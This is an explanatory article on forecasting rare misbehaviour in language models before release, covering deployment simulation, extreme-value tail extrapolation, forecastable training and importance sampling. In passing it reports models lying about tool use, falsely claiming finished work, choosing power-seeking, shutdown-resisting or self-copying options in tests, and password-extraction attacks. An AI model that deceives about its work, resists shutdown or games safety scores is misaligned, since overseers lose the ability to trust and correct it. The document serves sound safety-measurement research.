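In the first forecast, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's record. The last forecast was the worst of the 20. The simulation predicted that "calculator hacking" would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The predicted rate was 17,000 failures per billion answers, and the actual rate was 352,000, about 21 times as high.

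OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases, and that forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who knew only roughly which were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation.

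The researchers also compared the simulation with a tougher baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4's rate for each behaviour would equal GPT-5.2's real rate. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would produce, and it was no more accurate overall.

The simulation did better where the rate had changed a lot. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, it was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 for the others. A developer can't know beforehand which group a behaviour belongs to, but the first group is more relevant because a fix is supposed to produce a large change.

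The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes (92%) in the rate of disallowed content over three releases, compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors were in extremist content, where every model scored zero and so the score showed no change.

The hard prompts were also somewhat worse than the simulation at predicting GPT-5.4's actual rates. The simulation initially appeared to predict better in 8 of 9 categories, but after seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. After the correction, the simulation was better in 6 of 9.

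### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce deployment conditions. OpenAI separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. These replays use the messages GPT-5.4's users sent, so any difference from the real rate comes from the simulated conditions. Comparing the replayed rate with the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the different messages.

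The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that they generated answers with different software from that used to serve real users, and say they have since corrected this. If the simulated conditions had matched deployment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is encouraging about changes in usage, but it comes from one model change over a few months in a mature product. A new feature can attract requests that nobody sent before. Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A bound based on March's conversations may therefore be wrong for June's, even if the model stays the same.

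Suppose a developer replays 200,000 conversations with a fixed model and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 failures in 100,000 requests, or 15,000 in a billion. A change in usage as large as the worst one in OpenAI's study would raise this bound 2.5 times, to 37,500. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would raise it 21 times, to about 315,000, which is roughly the bound the developer would get from 10,000 tests with no failures if those tests matched deployment perfectly.

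### What the simulation is too small to find

If tests copy deployment faithfully, failures are also as rare in the tests as they are in deployment. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

Detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet takes more examples than detecting a known kind. The researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They assumed that their automated search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those with a rate above roughly 3 in 100,000.

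There is some evidence that the search works. A later run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the release in which calculator hacking first appeared, found the behaviour. But this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The assumption that the search finds every behaviour that appears ten times is largely untested.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because they act on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the responses of those systems. Without extra help, the imitation was poor. A model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, the figure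 rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That shows the runs look real, which matters for evaluation awareness, but it doesn't establish that the failure rates are right. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own earlier work for OpenAI employees, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the original work, roughly within the margin of error.

### Can outsiders do the same?

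Only the developer has recent private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether others could use the method by repeating it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. OpenAI had the newer models respond to 100,000 of the conversations and compared the results with the real rates.

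Estimates from WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, many of them very short. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in these tests at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

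The errors were much larger than average for the behaviours most relevant to agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined six such behaviours, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little work of this kind, so finding no failures in it is weak evidence about how an agent will behave.

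Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the graders increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, and the difference could be due to chance. It mattered more for some behaviours, such as hiding uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled.

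Public conversations may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to check the answers for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods gave the same ordering for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

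One explanation is that models which behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Another is that the Petri scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as agreeing too readily to requests, and that neither method measures rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which is right. If the second is right, a model could rank first on both methods while its rate of rare, serious failures remained unknown.

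## Can near-failures forecast failures not yet seen?

A set of tests with no failures can still contain near-failures. Suppose two models each pass 1,000 tests. For the first model, the most dangerous input had a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the bad behaviour. For the second, that chance was 1 in 50, and the model happened to answer safely. Counting failures gives both models the same upper bound on their failure rate, but the second is far more likely to fail in deployment.

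Jones and colleagues use near-failures to forecast failures not yet seen. They measure how close each test input comes to causing a failure, work out how much closer the worst input comes as the number of inputs grows, and extend that trend to the number of inputs in deployment. In Anthropic's summary of the work, they compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

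### From near-failures to a forecast

The developer first measures the elicitation probability p of each test input, then converts it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

The first logarithm spreads out very small probabilities so they fit on one graph. With only that logarithm, a rising line would eventually reach probabilities above 1. The second logarithm prevents this because the score grows without limit as p approaches 1.

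Next, the developer sorts the inputs by score and estimates how rare each of the ten highest scores is. Among 1,000 inputs, the highest score stands for roughly the "one-in-1,000 input", meaning that about one input in 1,000 scores at least that high. The tenth highest stands for the one-in-100 input. The developer plots these ten scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line, and extends it to rarer inputs. The score at any point on the line converts back into a probability:

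p = e^(−e^(−score)).

As a two-point example, suppose the one-in-100 input has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 input has 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by about 0.41 each time inputs become ten times rarer. The one-in-a-million input is three more tenfold steps away.

| Input | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
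| One in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| One in a million (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |
| One in a billion (forecast) | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Each step reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. With only one logarithm, each step would subtract 2 from the exponent, and the one-in-a-million input would have an impossible probability of 100.

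The forecast for the worst-query risk among n inputs is the elicitation probability that about one input in n exceeds. The line can also be used to estimate how rare inputs above a given probability are. In this example, about one input in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results for common inputs and from the line for rarer ones.

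If the line holds for all inputs, averaging the elicitation probabilities gives a residual failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, or 1,300 failures in a billion requests. About 90% of those failures come from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, so the estimate depends mostly on the part of the line that nobody has measured. It also lacks the 95% guarantee of the rule of three, which after 1,000 clean tests would give an upper bound of 3 million failures for the same billion requests.

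### Why expect a straight line?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a growing sample can follow only one of three patterns. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) distinguishes them by the tail of the distribution, the part that contains the rare high scores. In a heavy tail, scores climb faster and faster as inputs get rarer, while in a bounded tail they level off below a ceiling.

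The remaining pattern, called Gumbel or exponential, lies between these two. Inputs become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in score. If a step of 0.41 makes them ten times rarer, another step of 0.41 makes them ten times rarer again. A graph of score against the logarithm of rarity is therefore a straight line.

The theorem doesn't determine which pattern a model's scores will follow. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the training of language models, where prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. They suggest that searching more inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for that input might fall in the same way. This analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it. The theorem also describes a limit, and ten scores from a test of 1,000 inputs may be far from it.

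Other researchers are wary of extending a fitted tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* proposes several checks before relying on a fitted tail, including whether the result changes when the tail starts at a different score. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of error severity in language models, warns that its fitted slopes are not calibrated for extrapolation. It calculates severe errors per million queries directly from the observed results.

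### Forecasts of dangerous answers

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, to write 100,000 prompts designed to get the answer out of another model. They removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer and tried the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

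Measuring an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ by sampling would have required millions of responses to a single prompt. The researchers instead calculated the exact probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way the model could give the same information.

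They then drew small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They compared these forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set. The baseline therefore depends mainly on ordinary prompts, while the line is fitted to only the ten worst.

The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

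The line's forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but the errors varied widely. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer with one forecast can't tell whether it is among the usable majority or the very wrong minority.

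Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. In forecasts for 10,000 prompts, the line did no better than the baseline when both used 100 test prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the line's average error fell from a factor of about 140 to about 20, while the baseline's stayed above 100. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

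The baseline did far worse at forecasting a different quantity, the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a threshold such as 50%. The researchers used the probability of the key word alone here, and made forecasts only where prompts above the threshold were too rare to expect in the test set. The line was off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 because a modest error in the height of the tail becomes a huge error in how often prompts cross a high threshold.

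In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among at most 10,000. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When that probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the line predicted the rise three times out of four. Much of the improvement over the first experiment is probably because the probabilities were much higher and the forecasts extrapolated less far.

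### Forecasts of misaligned choices

A second set of experiments involved no attackers. Companies usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, such as to act as a sales or health assistant. Some of these instructions could make bad choices more likely. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts and then answer multiple-choice questions under them. Each question had one acceptable option and one in which the model sought power, resisted being shut down, or copied itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the bad option.

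The test and deployment sizes were the same as before. The next table converts the average errors from both sets of experiments into factors.

| What the researchers forecast | Average error of the line | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers: highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Dangerous answers: share of inputs above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
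| Dangerous answers: aggregate risk | 20-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices: share of inputs above 50% | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The errors for the highest probability of a misaligned choice were small partly because many of those forecasts were easy. On some questions, the model already chose the misaligned option with a probability above 50% under at least one system prompt in the test set, so the probability couldn't double. On the other questions, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged the probability over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

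24% of the line's forecasts for individual questions were too low, compared with about 90% of the baseline's. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two printed options may still be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

In all these experiments, the test and deployment inputs came from the same distribution, and the deployment was at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. A billion requests is five orders of magnitude more than 10,000 tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such sizes with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, which seems optimistic. The ten highest scores, to which the line is fitted, always span a single factor of ten in rarity, so the line would have to extend beyond them by five times the length they cover.

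Small measurement errors also grow as the forecast reaches further beyond the tested inputs. In the worked example, doubling the probability of the one-in-1,000 input raises the forecast for the one-in-a-million input from 6.5% to 14%, and halving it lowers the forecast to 2.6%.

Angell and colleagues made similar predictions using the probability of any harmful answer rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. They used a random 30% of their estimates for 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both, so the result is more a check on the measurements than a test of long-range forecasting.

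### More attempts at the same input

Another kind of forecast covers people who send the same request repeatedly. If an input elicits the bad behaviour with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail to elicit it is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average of this chance over many inputs often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law in which each doubling of k reduces the average by the same factor.

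*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Inputs with high elicitation probabilities usually produce the failure within a few attempts, so after many attempts the average depends on the few inputs with very low probabilities. For example, if elicitation probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of inputs that had not produced the failure after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99.

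The power law doesn't hold if too few inputs are resistant. All 159 harmful prompts tested on Llama 3 8B eventually worked, and the model's resistance fell faster than any power law.

These power laws depend on the inputs that are hardest to break, while the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on those that are easiest to break. Evidence for one trend therefore doesn't support the other. A developer worried about rare failures among a billion different requests needs forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

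### Three ways the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the forecast's error for the worst deployment input into error from noise, from curvature of the tail, and from rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. This analysis appears in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a revised and retitled version of their May 2026 paper.

Noise arises because the test inputs are drawn at random. The highest score among 1,000 inputs is not exactly that of the one-in-1,000 input. About one test set in ten will include a one-in-10,000 input, which the method will treat as a one-in-1,000 input, making the line too steep. Such errors don't cancel out, and with ten points and the usual way of assigning rarities, forecasts tend to be too high. In the worked example, a forecast for ten times as many inputs would typically be about double the true highest probability.

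This bias fits the finding that only about a third of the forecasts for dangerous answers were too low. Assigning rarities differently can remove the bias, but the random scatter remains even if the tail is perfectly straight.

How far the scores curve away from a straight line depends on the model. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The one-in-100 score is 2.33 and the one-in-1,000 score is 3.09. A straight line through them predicts 5.38 for the one-in-a-million input, which is higher than the true score of 4.75. If the tail is heavy enough that scores bend upward, the forecast is too low. A bell curve approaches the Gumbel pattern in the limit, so its forecast error would shrink with a large enough test set, but the error can be substantial at practical sizes.

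Kinds of input missing from the test are the most dangerous source of error, because they always make the forecast too low. If the model always fails on one odd format that the test doesn't include, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and they can form a perfect line that has nothing to do with the odd format. If scores on common inputs carry no information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict this failure.

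A shift between test and deployment inputs adds another error, which can be hard to detect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases. Their example changes only two inputs in every n, where n is the size of the deployment, but those two inputs can determine the worst-query risk.

### Forecasts that were too low for eleven models

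Schwarzer and Niekum wanted to test the method on prompts that nobody had designed for the purpose, so they used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and drew each test set 200 times.

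With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the true value was 55 times the forecast for the smallest, 5 times for the next smallest and 246 times for the largest.

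This is good evidence that the line can fail on real prompts, but weaker evidence about how often, because 44 prompts is a very small test, the range uses each model's worst result, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm.

Other scores gave errors in the opposite direction. Forecasts from 5,000 WildChat prompts to 50,000 were too high on average for four of five scores, including reply length and average unpredictability. A likely reason is that some scores have a ceiling, and the line continues straight past it.

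The direction of the forecast's error can change with the size of the test. For a score based on offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the simple straight-line forecast becomes accurate. At each step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. Then they check the result on new sets of inputs.

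A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. For example, if the forecast is too low, training could raise the test scores until the line is steep enough to correct it. This happened in an early version without safeguards, where the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of a failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The main safeguard is a filter on the training signal, which lets a score influence the model only when the change would lower that score. A separate penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original. The filter doesn't guarantee every score falls, because all inputs share the same model and a change made for one can affect another's score.

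The main language experiment was a password game. The model was given a secret password in its instructions and told never to reveal it, and each input was an attempt to extract the password. About 0.3% of the inputs were attacks that a search algorithm had optimised against the original model. A test set of 44 inputs usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the original forecast was usually too low.

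On passwords absent from the model's training data, the method reduced the squared error about 60-fold, and the typical error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2. Training the model directly against leaks reduced the squared error less than 6-fold, as did correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model.

That comparison needs some caution, because the direct training damaged the model. After direct training, the model gave normal replies to at most 9 of 16 ordinary prompts, compared with at least 14 after the new method. Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. If that number is right, passwords will practically never leak, and the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters.

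In a second setting, a small program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. Training it only to do the task better improved the forecast 15-fold, about the same as the new method's 14-fold. The new method did better only after a further correction to both forecasts, which brought the improvement to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for the task training.

A gentler version may be more useful. It limits how far scores can move from their original values and stops the training from improving the forecast just by squeezing the scores closer together. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, and left the model nearly unchanged. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. These gains are modest. In one WildChat set shown in detail, the typical error fell from a factor of about 30 to a factor of about 4.

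A good forecast can mislead. In an earlier attempt on WildChat, the errors fell at every model size, but the models had stopped working and mostly replied with asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour checked a token before the visible reply, so it missed the damage. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those results as evidence for their method.

They also checked whether training had moved password leaks to later in the answer, since the score covered only the first token. In 8,064 sampled answers, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times, including 170 times after the first token, while the trained model never leaked it. By the rule of three, the trained model's leak rate is below about 0.04%, or 0.15% if the four answers to each prompt count as one test. This rules out the simplest form of evasion, but 8,064 answers are far too few to confirm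 a forecast of one leak in 10⁴⁰.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most of the inputs were artificial. The deployments were only 8 to 20 times as large as the test sets, so the forecasts extrapolated much less far than those of Jones and colleagues. Training also requires scores from a large set of inputs like those in deployment. A developer who has such a set could often test on it directly, so the method makes most sense when the same model will need many later forecasts from small samples.

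### What changes after a fix

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a fix can lower every score without changing the shape of the tail. In that case, if the line was too low for rare inputs before the fix, it will be too low by the same amount afterwards.

Even if the line is perfectly accurate, test inputs can make a fix look better than it is. In the worked example, a fix that lowers every score by 0.69 doubles every exponent.

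| Input | Elicitation probability before the fix | After the fix | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 1,000,000-fold |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| One in a million | 6.5% | 0.43% | 15-fold |
| One in a billion | 45% | 20% | 2-fold |

A developer who tests 1,000 inputs would see the worst one improve about 10,000-fold. But the residual failure rate falls only about 50-fold, from 1,300 failures in a billion requests to 26, because most failures come from rarer inputs that improved much less. The developer should rerun the forecast on the fixed model instead of scaling the old forecast by the improvement seen in tests.

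Many fixes will also lower some scores more than others. If one request in a million uses an odd format that still fails every time, the new line would still forecast 26 failures in a billion requests, but the true number would be about 1,026. The bound for kinds of input missing from the tests applies here too, even if the line looks straight.

If the developer uses the score to train the fix, the model may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. For example, if the score is the probability of one dangerous sentence, training could make that sentence almost impossible while the model still gives the same information in other words. The near-failures would disappear from the graph, and the forecast would be misleadingly low.

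Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking a trained model with measurements not used in training. For example, a developer who trained against a fixed sentence could sample whole answers and have a different grader look for any version of the dangerous information.

A successful fix can also leave too few failures to measure. The method needs ten inputs with usable scores, but an input with no failures in 100 sampled answers has an estimated failure probability of zero, which has no finite score. When fewer than ten prompts had a failure in 100 answers, Jones and colleagues sampled 500 answers per prompt, which is still far too few to measure a probability of one in a million. They suggest saving effort by dropping inputs that are clearly not among the ten worst, or by using importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used. Parulekar and Liu suggest using their own estimates for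 individual inputs in such forecasts.

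## How does importance sampling measure very rare failures?

Importance sampling can measure the probability that a prompt elicits a failure when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling. It draws answers from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference between that distribution and the tested model's own. For language models, the proposal is usually a less safe version of the same model.

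### The reweighting formula

Take one fixed request. Let P(y) be the probability that the real model writes the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum, over all possible answers, of

P(y) × h(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

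In this form, the sum is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. The developer can therefore estimate the sum by drawing n answers from the proposal, adding up the weights P(y)/Q(y) of the failures, and dividing by n. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the real model counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The method suits language models because software can calculate both probabilities exactly from the answer's tokens. The developer needs the real model only to score each answer, not to write it.

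The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. This is true of any proposal that gives at least some probability to every failure the real model can produce. But the choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies between repetitions. The variance of a single draw is the sum of

P(y)² × h(y) / Q(y)

over all answers, minus the square of the elicitation probability. A term in this sum becomes huge if the proposal hardly ever writes a failing answer that the real model is fairly likely to write.

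The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the real model. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal in practice because it depends on the probability the developer wants to estimate, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains. Practical methods approximate it instead.

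### Two hundred failures in 1,000 answers

Suppose the real model fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the proposal fails 20% of the time. A thousand answers from the proposal will include about 200 failures. Their average weight is 10⁻⁵/0.2, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is

200 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵.

If all the weights are equal, the standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 25 million answers to be as accurate.

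In practice the weights are unequal, and the saving is much smaller. If ten of the 200 failures carry nearly all the weight, the estimate is about as uncertain as a count of ten, with a standard error of about 30%. Long answers make this worse. If the proposal makes each token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the real model does, it makes the whole answer about 17,000 times as likely. So a heavily altered model may be a poor proposal even if it fails often.

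Importance sampling also doesn't remove the grader's errors. In this example, harmless answers have an average weight of 1.25, because the proposal produces them slightly less often than the real model does. If the grader wrongly flags one typical harmless answer in the 1,000, the error adds 0.125 percentage points to the estimate, which is 125 times the true rate. Such an error is easy to spot because that answer has a far larger weight than the other flagged answers. A person should read the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone relies on the estimate.

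### When the proposal misses half of the failures

Now suppose the real model can fail in two ways. It gives the dangerous information openly with probability 5 in a million, and it hides the information in a poem with the same probability. The proposal often gives the information openly but almost never hides it in a poem.

| Kind of failure | Probability under the real model | Probability under the proposal | Expected number in 1,000 draws | Average weight |
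|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 in a million | 20% | 200 | 0.000025 |
| Hidden in a poem | 5 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 5 |

In 999 out of 1,000 repetitions, no poem appears and the estimate is about 5 in a million, half the true value. In the other repetition, a single poem raises the estimate to about 0.5%, or 500 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all repetitions equals the true value, but a developer who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an estimate of about half that value.

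The usual checks don't detect that the poems are missing. The developer sees 200 failures with similar weights and calculates a standard error of about 6%. Another common check is whether the weights of all answers, including harmless ones, average 1. Leaving out the poems lowers that average to 0.999995, which nobody could distinguish from 1.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved for a simple case that importance sampling can miss a whole region of failures and give an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a failure is any value above 4 or below −3. A proposal centred on 4 produces many failures on the high side and practically none on the low side. The estimate settles near 3 in 100,000 with a small apparent error, but the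 true probability is about 1 in 700, 44 times as high. They also proved that a mixture of proposals works efficiently if it covers every main region of failure. A tester has to find those regions first, and in driverless car testing, which the paper addresses, engineers may not know all the ways a car can fail.

Developers often mix the original model into the proposal. If a tenth of the answers come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10, so a rare poem can no longer cause such a large overestimate. But the poems are still missing from almost every run, because 100 answers from the original model have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one. For failures that the less safe version never produces, the 95% upper confidence bound is still 3%, from the rule of three applied to those 100 answers. Importance sampling can therefore give a very precise estimate of the failures the proposal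 produces, but it provides little information about the rest.

### A less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model whose internal activity they have shifted so that it refuses less often. A copy is a better proposal than an unrelated model because it writes in nearly the same style as the original, which keeps the importance weights from varying too much.

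Three settings control how far the proposal departs from the original model. The first is the strength of the shift. The second is the share of the original model's probabilities mixed in at each token, which ensures that the proposal can write anything the original can. Mixing limits how much each token can increase the weight, but these limits multiply over a long answer, so the weights can still become large. The third is the point after which the original model writes the rest of the answer. Both probabilities are the same from then on, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. This works well when the opening largely determines whether the model refuses.

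The researchers used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. They drew answers with randomly chosen settings and picked out the harmful ones. They scored every combination of settings by how likely it would have been to produce those harmful answers, giving more weight to answers that the original model was more likely to write. They used the highest-scoring combination as the proposal for all the requests. It gave more accurate estimates than the other shift strengths they tried, including stronger ones that produced more harmful answers.

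This selection can only use failures that turn up in the trial run. If none of the settings produces the poem, the trial run gives no basis for choosing a setting that might produce it. Arief and colleagues give the same warning about the cross-entropy method in general.

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would usually find no failures. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested with 20 leading questions each. Its advantage over plain sampling was greatest for the rarest bad behaviour.

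### How far down has anyone checked?

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, leaving out requests with no failures in those samples. A request will often have no failures if its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and will usually have none if it is 1 in 100,000. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only if it happened to fail at least once, and plain sampling would then put its probability at least ten times too high. The check is good evidence for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, weaker evidence at 1 in 10,000, and almost none below that.

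Some published estimates are far lower. For one request about making somebody feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. The true probability may be that low, or the proposal may have found only harmful answers that the original model would hardly ever write and missed likelier ones. Checking the estimate by plain sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers.

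Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the estimator at a lower probability. They measured how often a very small model trained on children's stories turned a particular opening into a toxic story. About a million plain samples produced only 13 toxic stories, for an estimated probability of 1.24 in 100,000.

With 14,336 samples per run, the estimator of Angell and colleagues gave an average failure probability of 1.67 in 100,000. About 11% of runs returned zero, while plain sampling with the same number of samples would return zero about 84% of the time, so importance sampling was much better at detecting that the failure existed. But it was no better at measuring the probability. The standard deviation between runs was more than twice the average, and plain sampling would have had a slightly smaller one.

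Liu and colleagues also tested the estimator on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where its average errors ranged from 31% to 129% in three categories. These results are less informative because the proposal, which should produce failures more often than the original model, hardly did so. For disinformation, it gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original model. Liu and colleagues were also comparing the estimator with their own method, and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would have.

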